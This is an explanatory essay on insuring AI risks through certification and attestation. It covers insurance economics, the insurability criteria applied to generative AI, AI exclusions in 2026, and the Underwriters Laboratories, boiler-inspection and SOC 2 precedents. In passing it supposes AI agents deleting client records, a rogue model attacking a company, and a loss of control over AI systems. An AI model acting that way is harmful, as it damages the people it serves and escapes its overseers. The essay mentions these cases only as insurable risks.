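# Whether AI Risks Can Be Insured Through Certification and Attestation

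## What insurers need to know about a risk, and what a certificate tells them

AI insurance covers losses that AI systems cause to the businesses that build or use them, and to other people. A chatbot may give a customer wrong advice, a screening tool may unlawfully reject applicants, or an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as sending messages or editing files) may delete a client's records. A few insurers sell policies specifically for these losses. Much more of the cover, if it exists at all, comes from ordinary liability and cyber policies that were written without considering AI.

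Insurers that cover AI risks have to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, with little past experience to go on. One proposed source of the missing information is certification, in which an outside body examines a system or a company against a published standard and attests to the result. Insurers already rely on outside checks for electrical goods, boilers and cloud software, and several companies and legislatures want them to do the same for AI. Whether that can work depends on what an insurer needs to know to set a price, and how much of that information a certificate can provide.

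### Pooling, pricing and losses that arrive together

A firm with a 2% chance each year of losing $1 million has an expected yearly loss of $20,000. It loses nothing in most years and $1 million in a bad one, and it would pay somewhat more than $20,000 a year to remove that uncertainty. An insurer can accept the offer because it covers many such firms. Across 1,000 of them, it should expect 20 claims a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation (roughly, the usual distance from that average) is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4 claims, so a year with 35 claims would be very unusual.

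An insurer charges the expected loss plus a loading, which pays for its expenses, its profit and the capital it keeps for bad years. The loading grows when the insurer distrusts its own estimate. If the chance of loss might be 1% or 5%, a prudent underwriter charges as if it were near 5%, and many customers will then find the price too high.

The arithmetic depends heavily on the losses being independent. Suppose the same 1,000 firms share a single cause of loss, so that either all of them suffer it in a given year or none does. The expected total is still $20 million a year, but the insurer now pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $1 billion in the other. It needs to have $1 billion available, whereas about $35 million would have covered almost any year if the losses were independent. When losses hit many policyholders together because they share a cause, insurers call them correlated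 losses.

Partial correlation also limits how much pooling reduces an insurer's risk. If σ is the standard deviation of one firm's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' losses, the standard deviation of the average loss falls towards σ√ρ as the pool grows, but never below it. In the example σ is about $140,000, so a correlation of only 0.05 keeps the standard deviation above about $31,000 per firm, which is more than the expected loss. With 1,000 firms and independent losses, it would be about $4,400. Businesses that build their products on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model from one supplier, are obvious candidates for correlated losses.

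### What the customer knows and the insurer does not

Real customers differ in how risky they are. Suppose half of the firms are careful, with the 2% chance of loss and the expected cost of $20,000, and the other half are careless, with a 10% chance and an expected cost of $100,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone the average, $60,000 before any loading. That is less than a careless firm's expected loss but three times a careful firm's. If careful firms would pay at most $40,000 for insurance, they won't buy it. The insurer is left with the careless firms, whose claims average $100,000, and must raise the price or give up the business.

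This is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them from the rest. George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the theory in the 1970s. They predicted that cover shrinks or disappears where insurers cannot verify what buyers know. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies this prediction to AI.

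Moral hazard arises after the sale, because a firm gains less from having staff review its chatbot's answers once the insurer pays for the mistakes. If the review lapses and the chance of loss rises from 2% to 4%, the expected cost doubles but the premium stays the same. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer and attaching conditions to the policy. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, a group of insurance company chief executives, lists model audits, third-party certifications, duties to report, and limits on use as conditions an insurer might impose for AI.

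The same study includes a survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI losses, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Interest was higher among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a serious failure, which Jia and colleagues read as a hint of adverse selection. This is weak evidence, because adverse selection requires a difference in risk that stays hidden after the insurer has asked about it. An insurer can ask an applicant how often it uses generative AI and whether it has had a serious failure, and set the premium accordingly.

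Much about how clients use AI is currently hidden from insurers, partly because insurers have not asked. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 market participants by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London market. The association described insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI", noted that underwriters collect little data on it, and warned that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

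### Certificates, attestations, accreditation and inspection

An insurer that wants to see more can go and look for itself, or it can rely on someone else who has looked.

Certification is a third party's statement that a product, a system or an organisation meets a published standard, so an insurer can read what the holder had to do. But what is certified may not be what causes a loss. ISO 42001, for instance, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A company that meets it has policies, responsibilities and reviews in place, but its chatbot may still give customers false refund terms.

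An attestation is an independent auditor's signed opinion on claims that a company makes about its own controls. Its usefulness to an insurer depends largely on what those claims cover. If management claims only that it restricts access to its servers, the insurer cannot learn from a clean opinion whether anyone tests the model.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and independent. It gives an insurer a reason to believe that body's findings about an AI system, but no information about the system itself.

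Unlike all of these, an insurer's own inspection is done by people who answer to the company that will pay the claims if they miss something. They can also ask about the specific losses that the policy covers and see confidential material. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, sells cover for AI performance on this basis. According to Jia and colleagues, experts carry out due diligence and the price depends on the model's error rate. Such inspections are expensive because every insurer has to repeat the work for every applicant, and on a small policy the inspection could cost as much as the premium. One certificate, by contrast, can serve any number of insurers and customers.

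The firm that wants the certificate usually also chooses and pays the certifier. This gives the certifier an incentive to be lenient, known as an issuer-pays conflict. An insurer can calculate how much leniency it can tolerate.

The earlier example had 500 careful firms and 500 careless ones. If 90% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones would pass a certifier's examination, the certified group contains 450 careful firms, with total expected losses of $9 million, and 100 careless firms, with total expected losses of $10 million. That is $19 million across 550 firms, or about $34,500 each, while the 450 firms without a certificate average about $91,100. The insurer can now offer certified firms a premium below $40,000, and careful firms will buy at that price. The market that had collapsed at a premium of $60,000 can exist again, even though almost one certified firm in five is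 careless.

Now suppose the certifier becomes more lenient and passes 80% of the careless firms. Careful firms behave as before and pass at the same rate. The certified group now contains 450 careful and 400 careless firms, with total expected losses of $49 million, or about $57,600 per firm. That is only about $2,400 below the price for all firms pooled together, so the careful firms leave again, and the insurer learns almost nothing from the certificate.

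By Bayes' rule, the odds that a certified firm is careful equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of careful firms' pass rate to careless firms' pass rate. Under the strict certifier, that ratio is 90 to 20, or 4.5, so even odds become 4.5 to 1. Under the lenient one, it is 90 to 80, or 1.125, so even odds become only 1.125 to 1. A standard that nearly every applicant meets can therefore be a sensible list of good practice and still be useless for setting prices.

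The example makes the insurer's task easier by assuming that it knows the pass rates. A real insurer has to infer them from claims, which requires enough customers. If it insured all 1,000 firms, it would see about 19 claims a year from the certified group and 41 from the smaller uncertified group, and the difference would soon be clear. If it insured only 50, it would see about one claim a year against two, and chance could hide the difference for years. The example also assumes that firms' carefulness is fixed. In practice, some careless firms will improve in order to pass, so the certificate may be worth having for the losses it prevents, even if it sorts customers poorly. No pass rate, however strict, shows whether losses are correlated, since all 550 certified firms could depend on one supplier.

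### Nine tests of insurability

Insurability is the degree to which a private insurer can price a risk, pool it and pay for it. It is usually judged by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* in 1982. Five are actuarial, two concern the market, and two concern society and law. Jia and colleagues applied all nine to generative AI and graded each as minimal challenges, some challenges, or a violation of insurability under traditional models.

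| Criterion | What the insurer needs | What Jia and colleagues found for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses strike by chance, at a rate the insurer can predict | Hard to judge where nobody validates the outputs systematically |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst case stays within the insurer's means | **Violation.** Faulty code, or failures in health care or finance, could cause catastrophic losses that spread across industries |
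| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | **Violation.** Misinformation at scale or fines over copyright could make the average unusually high |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses occur, among enough similar customers, to support an estimate | Scarce data and very varied uses make estimates difficult now; enough losses should accumulate in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer does not know far more about the risk than the insurer does | **Violation.** Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how firms manage them, which invites moral hazard and adverse selection |
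| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover losses and costs, and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises the price and may squeeze smaller firms |
| Acceptable limits | Customers find the maximum payout worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make policymakers less willing to accept some products |
| Legal permissibility | The cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing, so insurers find the risk hard to define |

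The three violations are all actuarial, and Jia and colleagues highlight them in their summary. The other six criteria received milder grades. CSIS's opening list of judgments mistakenly names loss frequency as a violation instead of average loss, though its detailed discussion has the correct three. Jia and colleagues call the grading inherently subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion, so the grades are not measurements.

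Of the three, certification mainly addresses information asymmetry, though the tools are young. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, in a contribution to the Geneva study, pointed out that indicators of good AI governance such as ISO 42001 are still evolving and that no established certification system exists for AI itself. He added that models change as they learn, which makes it hard to decide when to assess them. Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, was more hopeful in the same study. He thought an insurer doesn't need to understand how a model works internally, because it can evaluate an application by how well its outputs perform. If he is right, a certificate based on testing could give insurers useful information about a system even if nobody can explain how it works.

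Average loss is less settled than the grade suggests. CSIS cites four losses and claims: 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. CSIS treats these as one failure mode whose severity ranges over six orders of magnitude, but they look more like four different perils. Fraudsters outside Arup deceived its staff, and Anthropic settled over pirated books in its training data, not over anything its model told a customer. An insurer that priced fire, theft and libel as a single risk would find no stable average either. If the insurer separates the perils, some may have ordinary average losses, and a certificate can then address a particular peril.

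CSIS argues that every other failure becomes easier to repair once insurers can see what their customers are doing. This is only partly true of the maximum possible loss. An insurer that knows which supplier each customer uses can protect its solvency by stopping sales once too many customers depend on the same supplier. But this does not reduce the possible loss, and the customers the insurer turns away still need cover.

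### Where cover stood in 2026

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary unrelated to the international standards body, publishes the standard wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies. These remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when the harm arises from generative AI. Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might be enough for the insurer to deny cover.

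State regulators have mostly allowed insurers to exclude AI-related damages. According to CSIS, the news outlet The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions. CSIS also counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for them in 2026. These figures don't measure how many insurers use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude but said it had no current plans to use it.

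CSIS also relies on a chart in the Geneva study that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight lines of business insurance. The chart marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS presents this as evidence that the industry is retreating, but it is poor evidence of that. Jia and colleagues adapted the chart from material that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed. Many of the combinations would also be uncovered whatever caused the loss. For example, an employment policy does not pay for patent infringement.

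*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 16 September 2026, is the best attempt to establish what policies provide. For the paper, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, read insurers' filings with state regulators, along with incident databases, lawsuits and state laws. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reported that they sorted insurers into three groups, and that the same insurer can fall into different groups for different products.

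Some insurers, such as Berkley, exclude AI. Others sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes losses from AI. Munich Re covers underperformance, hallucination and bias, among other things. AXA XL covers firms that develop their own AI applications against poisoned training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the cyber insurer Coalition covers certain security failures and deepfake fraud. Several start-ups sell standalone AI policies, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which pairs its insurance with a certificate for AI agents. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) sees the exclusions as an opportunity for such specialists; he has since joined AIUC. The specialist market is small, and CSIS estimates that one customer can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of cover.

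The largest group of insurers has policies that neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. Romanosky and Robinson observed that such policies might still pay for AI losses, but that disputes are more likely. They identified the insurers that exclude AI from the filings and inferred the size of the silent group by elimination. The filings are also incomplete. Standalone AI policies are on sale, but none had appeared in the filings of state-licensed insurers when the two wrote, and they had no data on how many insurers had adopted ISO's AI exclusions. ISO's forms as a whole appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but that figure does not measure how many policies contain the AI exclusions.

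AIUC estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI lies in silent cover and is largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC profits if insurers believe this, so the precise figure deserves some caution, though RAND reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In the Geneva survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI.

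Romanosky and Robinson found that 150 of 249 generative-AI lawsuits in one database concerned intellectual property or improper training by developers, while 599 of 713 public incidents in another involved misinformation or deepfakes. The lawsuits and the recorded incidents therefore largely involve different harms. A certifier that tests whether a deployed product gives accurate answers would examine neither where the training data came from nor a stranger's misuse of a voice-cloning tool. An insurer could still learn something useful from such a test about claims by dissatisfied customers, but these so far make up a modest part of the record.

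### Are the worries exaggerated?

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American scholars of tort and insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI are exaggerated. Despite its red marks, the Geneva study contains considerable support for their conclusion. Jia and colleagues judge older, narrower AI systems that classify or predict to be relatively insurable already. They expect generative AI to follow the path of cyber insurance, which began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and very low limits and widened as insurers gained experience. Insurers can cover a new risk that fails several of Berliner's tests, provided they start small. Munich Re already insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and most of the difficulties in the table are smaller for a product that specific. The exclusions can also fit this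 account, since insurers removed cyber losses from general policies before a separate market for them developed.

The reply is that the cyber precedent took about 20 years, by CSIS's estimate, and that businesses are adopting AI much faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an insurance market for AI agents, argues that agents are also becoming harder to insure. It considers a risk insurable if insurers can reliably profit at premiums that businesses are willing to pay. But agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, and the exposure in existing policies is largely unpriced. If that is right, waiting for claims experience to accumulate is a poor plan, because past claims will involve older agents that differ from the ones being insured.

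Neither side yet has the claims data to settle the matter, and they disagree partly because their arguments fit losses of different sizes. The optimists' case is stronger for an error by one company's system, with a limit of a few million dollars, because insurers already sell that cover. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds virtually no cover for society-scale events above $50 billion, such as bioterrorism carried out with AI or a loss of control over AI systems, and its proposals for better pricing would help only marginally there. Cover at that scale would need other sources of capital and purpose-built institutions.

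## Underwriters Laboratories: certifying electrical goods

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an American organisation that tests products and lets manufacturers put its mark on the ones that pass. Fire insurers helped set it up in 1894, when electric light was new and often dangerous. People who want to insure AI through certification cite UL as a precedent, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist do in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Dattani and Kvist have an interest in the comparison because they co-founded AIUC. Whether the precedent fits AI depends on how UL worked and what sort of hazard it dealt with.

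### A laboratory for fire insurers

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. Builders had run miles of untried wiring close to façades of jute and plaster, and the insurers remembered the fire of 1871, which destroyed more than 17,500 buildings in the city. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer and inspector for Boston's fire underwriters. Merrill had already urged his Boston employers to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they had turned him down. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the Chicago insurers wrote the policies at least partly because of his inspections.

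Merrill then founded the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau with backing from fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers. Underwriters Laboratories' *129 Years* records that he had $350 of equipment. His room, above a fire patrol station, was also used as a hayloft. His first report, in March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper whose maker called it fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbent, and that it was not an electrical insulator. In 1895 he and his assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to contribute, which gave Merrill access to hundreds of insurance companies.

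UL's findings gained legal force through building and electrical codes. The National Fire Protection Association, which fire underwriters had founded in 1896, used UL's test data to write model codes. Under a 1914 agreement, UL alone judged whether a device was suitable, while the two associations worked with it on installation rules. Model codes become binding only when a state or city adopts them. Most states and cities do, according to CSIS, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly. The UL label also helped sell goods, so shops as well as builders had a reason to want it.

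### How a lamp socket earned its label

A lamp socket can start a fire if a loose contact overheats or the insulation breaks down. A manufacturer that wanted UL's label for its sockets could begin by reading the written standard for that class of goods. UL issued its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. By the early 1920s, the first volume of its national standards ran to more than 500 pages.

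The manufacturer then applied, described the socket and sent as many samples as the engineers asked for, often a good number for a small device. The engineers tested the socket under conditions it might meet in use, then made them harsher until it failed. Such tests can be quick because the physics is simple. The heat produced in a contact equals its resistance times the square of the current, so a socket carrying twice its rated current has to shed four times the heat. An overload may reveal in hours a weakness that would take years to appear in ordinary home use.

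The engineers could not approve the socket by themselves. Their findings went to a council of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, who had no business interest in the result. In 1916 the process took about a month on average. About half of the products failed. UL refused to advise manufacturers on fixing them, but a manufacturer could make changes and pay for another test. If the socket passed, UL sent the result to its branches and to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins.

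A manufacturer could send UL its best socket for approval and then sell cheaper ones in the shops. Merrill told fire-protection engineers in 1914 that testing a sample was "of itself, insufficient". *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints the speech, in which Merrill said that 60% of the laboratory's work took place outside its own buildings. Inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily where necessary, and allowed labels only on goods that matched the approved sample. They had a handbook for each product and used a checklist to inspect the first lot. UL also re-examined products at least once a year. In some industries it obtained articles that customers had used for months or years, retested them, and compared the defects of different makes every month.

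The rule that products must match the sample also covered design changes. If a manufacturer gave a socket a thinner contact or a different insulating material, it could not label the socket until UL had examined the new version. By 1923 manufacturers were using 50 million labels a month.

But the label covered only the product, not how people used it. Many households wired extensions with ordinary lamp cord. At 120 volts, a 60-watt lamp draws half an amp, while a 1,200-watt heater draws 10 amps, which is 20 times the current and produces 400 times the heat in the same cord. UL could not prevent this overheating by testing the cord more strictly, so it urged electricians to persuade their customers to replace such amateur wiring. At an early demonstration for insurers, Merrill's staff showed how quickly a light bulb could set fire to a paper lampshade, although each might be harmless alone.

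### Boilers: the insurer as inspector

A boiler's safety depends heavily on what happens after it leaves the factory. Scale builds up, plates corrode, and in the nineteenth century some operators put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. An insurer would have learned little about a ten-year-old boiler from a certificate issued when it was new. Boiler insurers therefore sent their own inspectors to check boilers repeatedly.

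The practice began in Manchester in 1855, when steam users formed an association that inspected its members' boilers but paid nothing if one exploded. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes how its committee rejected insurance because it would "induce a carelessness", the moral hazard argument. Rival companies began to sell inspection and insurance together in 1859, and by 1864 they had taken so much business that the association accepted financial liability for the boilers it inspected. However, some owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get cheap inspections, and an insurer with so little to lose sometimes did not bother to inspect.

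Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), now part of Munich Re, brought boiler insurance to the United States in 1866. According to HSB's own history, its rules soon became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers. Fitch's paper for actuaries, *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around the company's fiftieth anniversary, put the cost of inspection at about half of all premium income. Few insurers spend so large a share of their premiums on inspection. In the early days, $4,000 of cover cost $40 to $60 a year, so an insurer might spend $20 or $30 of that on inspecting the boilers.

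Fitch reported that inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. The boiler handbook *Steam* gives 198 recorded explosions for the whole country in 1887, so most dangerous defects evidently did not lead to an explosion within the year, and the defect count can't be read as a count of explosions prevented. Fitch also wrote that scientific inspection produced a declining loss ratio, meaning that explosions cost insurers less relative to premiums. That is better evidence of prevention, though it comes from inside the trade and covers only boilers that insurers had agreed to cover.

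### How much of the improvement came from inspection?

Bartrip counts 104 recorded boiler explosions in Britain in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s. Those in the 1860s killed 710 people. The yearly number then fell from 66 in 1870 to 38 in 1885, while the use of steam power kept growing.

Private inspection can explain only part of this fall. In 1870 inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. If those boilers were of average risk and inspection had then prevented every explosion among them, the national total would have dropped by at most a fifth, but it dropped by 42%. Inspection may have spread after 1870, which would raise that ceiling. However, witnesses told Parliament that the owners who paid for inspection were the careful ones anyway. Inspectors also had no power to shut a boiler down. The National Boiler Insurance Company could only refuse to renew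 its policies, and some of the boilers it dropped kept running, with disastrous results.

Bartrip's other possible explanations include mild steel, which began to replace wrought iron in 1865, machine riveting, better-trained staff and an 1880 law that made employers more liable for injuries. He does not divide the credit between them, and the records are probably not good enough to do so. The fall itself is also open to some doubt. According to Hansard, the president of the Board of Trade told Parliament in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. But he admitted that he had no certain count of boilers, and Parliament had widened the range of boilers covered by official reporting between those years, so the rate may have fallen despite his figures.

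American steamboats offer a better measure because historians have estimated how far people travelled on them. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) covers steamboats on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. It reports that explosions per million person-miles fell by more than 80%, from an average of 0.044 in 1825–29 to 0.008 in 1848–52. Congress passed a strict safety law in 1852, and over the next five years the average was 0.0024, about 70% lower again. A weaker law passed in 1838 had no such effect. The 1852 law does not explain all of the later fall, since better pumps and water gauges were spreading at about the same time. The paper looks for causes in technology, ownership and regulation, and does not include insurers in its explanation. Similarly, Fitch noticed fewer locomotive boiler explosions soon after federal regulators took control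 of the boilers' design and inspection, although most of these boilers were uninsured.

The figures for electrical goods are even weaker. Underwriters Laboratories credits itself with preventing "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths, which is too vague to be an estimate. One of its vice presidents put America's fire losses in 1921 at nearly $500 million, 27 years after Merrill's first test, but this does not show that the laboratory failed, because the country had grown and wired its homes in the meantime. Measuring the label's effect would require comparing fire rates for labelled and unlabelled sockets in similar houses. It is reasonable to believe that rejecting half of the products submitted kept some bad ones out of people's homes, but nobody can calculate from that the percentage of fires avoided.

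### Who paid, and why people went on trusting the mark

UL separated its finances from the National Board in 1917 and focused on testing for manufacturers, who paid the fees. This is an issuer-pays conflict, yet the mark kept its reputation. Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers who paid for its mistakes. He argues that manufacturers can pay for testing today because the person who buys a product is usually also the person it might injure. Buyers want safe goods, so manufacturers want a test that buyers will believe. He thinks this arrangement fails for frontier AI, where a rogue model might attack a company that is neither its developer nor its user.

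Contrary to this account, UL never made a clean switch from the insurers' control to the manufacturers'. Manufacturers backed the laboratory from the beginning, and its charter from the early 1900s already provided for contracts with them. Merrill himself objected to press notices that the National Board made large annual contributions, saying that a comparison with the published accounts would show them to be wrong. Insurers also stayed involved after 1917. A manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938, and underwriters sat on the councils that approved its findings. We therefore can't tell from UL's record whether insurers or manufacturers ought to pay.

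Weil's point about buyers is good but cannot be the whole explanation. He compares today's proposals for AI certifiers with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose leniency he blames on competition for the issuers' business. Investors who relied on those ratings were buyers with their own money at risk, yet the agencies were still lenient. A buyer may want a strict test but be unable to tell whether it was strict. In UL's case, an inspector, a retest or a fire was likely to reveal a bad socket. A manufacturer also had little to gain from an easier examiner if insurers did not recognise that examiner's findings. UL charged the same whether a product passed or failed, which removed the most direct reason for leniency, although any laboratory would still want repeat business.

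Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a position close to Weil's by a different argument. He finds that insurers can do much less to improve safety in product accidents than in accidents that harm outsiders, because market pressure already gives firms a reason to protect their customers. By that reasoning, UL is an odd leading example for insuring AI, since it worked mostly where insurers had least to add. The objection is somewhat weaker for the 1890s, when few buyers could tell a safe socket from a dangerous one. Trout counts such ignorance among the distortions that insurers may correct, and a trusted label is one way to correct it.

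### The conditions for product certification

UL's method depended on a product's design staying fixed. An inspector could compare a newly made socket with the approved sample, and the socket's design did not change after installation. Boilers did change in service, so a certificate for the original was not enough, and insurers paid heavily for repeated inspections.

The engineers also had to understand how the product failed. In the early nineteenth century, many people believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s with experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. Anyone who based a boiler standard on the old theory would have tested for the wrong thing. By Merrill's time, engineers knew why a contact overheats and could design the test around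 that cause.

Mistakes were discovered fairly quickly, because a faulty socket might cause a fire within months and the owner would make a claim. UL's newsletter regularly printed reports of electrical fires and accidents for its engineers to study. Asbestos shows what happens without such feedback. It did well in fire tests, and UL's work helped make it popular in houses and schools. The diseases it causes usually take decades to appear, and fire insurers would not have seen them in their claims.

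Finally, the losses were mostly independent, though making them so took a good deal of work. A defect in a popular socket could cause fires in many homes, but the fires would tend to happen at different times, and the first few gave UL a chance to withdraw the label. Boiler explosions were also mostly separate events. Fitch thought the danger of catastrophe in boiler insurance was "incomparably less" than in fire insurance, and one of the worst explosions he cited, at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. But in a city of wooden houses, a single bad socket could burn down a whole district, where the insurer might have policies on every street. Safer sockets made such a fire less likely to start, but stopping its spread took fire-resistant roofs, sprinklers and building codes.

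## SOC 2: auditing the controls of a service company

A company that runs other firms' payrolls over the internet may change its software every week. Its customers would learn little from tests of a sample, like those UL ran on lamp sockets, because the tested version would soon be replaced. An auditor can instead examine the company's controls, which are the routines it uses to keep the service secure and working. For example, the company might require a second engineer to approve every software change before release, and that rule may stay the same for years.

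SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls 2, is a widely used American audit of a service company's controls. An accountant examines the controls and signs an opinion on them, which the company shows to its customers. This makes SOC 2 an attestation, although many companies advertise it as a certification, as Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues noted in *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025). They also list insurers among those who can use such reports.

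### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

The method grew out of financial auditing. When a manufacturer hires a contractor to run its payroll, the manufacturer's auditor has to know whether the contractor's figures are reliable. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued a standard for reports on such contractors in 1982 and replaced it in 1992 with Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70). One auditor could examine the contractor and write a report for the auditors of all its customers.

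SAS 70 dealt with controls that affect financial statements. As companies moved more of their data to outside providers, they also wanted assurance about security and reliability, and providers tried to supply it with reports designed for financial auditing. Boritz and colleagues, who include a past and a present chair of the AICPA group responsible for SOC 2, cite this mismatch as a reason SOC 2 was created. The AICPA issued a successor to SAS 70 in 2010 and split the reports into SOC 1 and SOC 2 a year later. SOC 1 covers controls that matter to customers' financial statements, while SOC 2 covers how securely and reliably a system runs. The SOC 2 criteria came from work the AICPA had been doing since 1997, at first for online commerce. The AICPA still writes the criteria, and only certified public accountants can sign the reports.

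### What management writes and what the auditor signs

ContractPod Technologies sells software for managing contracts. Its product includes Leah, an AI analyst that reads contracts and fills in their key dates and obligations. The company's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers the year to 30 September 2024.

Management starts an engagement by describing its system, including the services, the infrastructure and its promises to customers. It then asserts in writing that the description is accurate and that its controls satisfy the AICPA's trust services criteria. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality, and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and management decides which of the other four to add. Management also writes the controls, because the criteria mostly specify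 what a company must achieve rather than how.

ContractPod added availability and confidentiality but left out processing integrity, the category that comes closest to covering whether Leah reads a contract correctly. Leah could miss a renewal date, and a customer could have to pay for another year, even if every control the auditor examined worked as described.

Management also decides what counts as part of the system. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, obtained a report on the platform that runs its tests. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) excludes from its scope developers' sandboxes, where engineers try things out, and accounts outside the live system. An attacker who got in through a sandbox would be using a route the auditor had not examined.

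METR's report is Type 1, so the auditor judged only whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date, 1 August 2025. ContractPod's is Type 2, so its auditor also tested whether the controls operated over the whole year. The difference matters to an insurer because a company could pass a Type 1 examination in August and ignore its own rules from September. A Type 2 period can be shorter than a year. Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers six months.

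Most service companies depend on subcontractors, and the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) describes two ways management can deal with them, the inclusive method and the carve-out method. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, management lists the kinds of controls it assumes the subcontractor has, and the auditor doesn't check them. ContractPod carved out Microsoft's Azure cloud, and METR carved out Amazon's. ContractPod built Leah partly on technology from OpenAI, but its auditor names only Azure in the paragraph on scope. An insurer worried about correlated losses would have to find the AI suppliers in management's description of the product. ContractPod's auditor also assumed that customers would operate certain controls themselves, and didn't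 test those either.

The auditor gives an opinion on whether, "in all material respects", the description is fair, the controls were well designed and, for Type 2, the controls operated effectively. A Type 2 report also lists each test and its result. If a control failed in one of the sampled cases, the auditor records an exception. The auditor can still give a clean opinion despite a few exceptions if the company's other controls make up for them, but will qualify the opinion for a more serious failure. An insurer that reads only the opinion will therefore miss some of the most useful information in the report.

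### Following one control: approval of software changes

Security criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes before putting them into its live system. SOC2Auditors' *A Practical Guide to SOC 2 Change Management Controls* applies the criterion to changes in infrastructure, settings and databases as well as applications. The AICPA adds "points of focus" to each criterion, which suggest what a good control would cover. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the points revised in 2022 stress that nobody should approve or test their own work.

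A company might turn this into a rule that a second engineer must approve each change after automated tests pass and before release. To test whether the company followed the rule, the auditor first needs a list of every change made during the period. The list should come from the system that releases the software, because a list taken from the approval records would omit any change that skipped approval.

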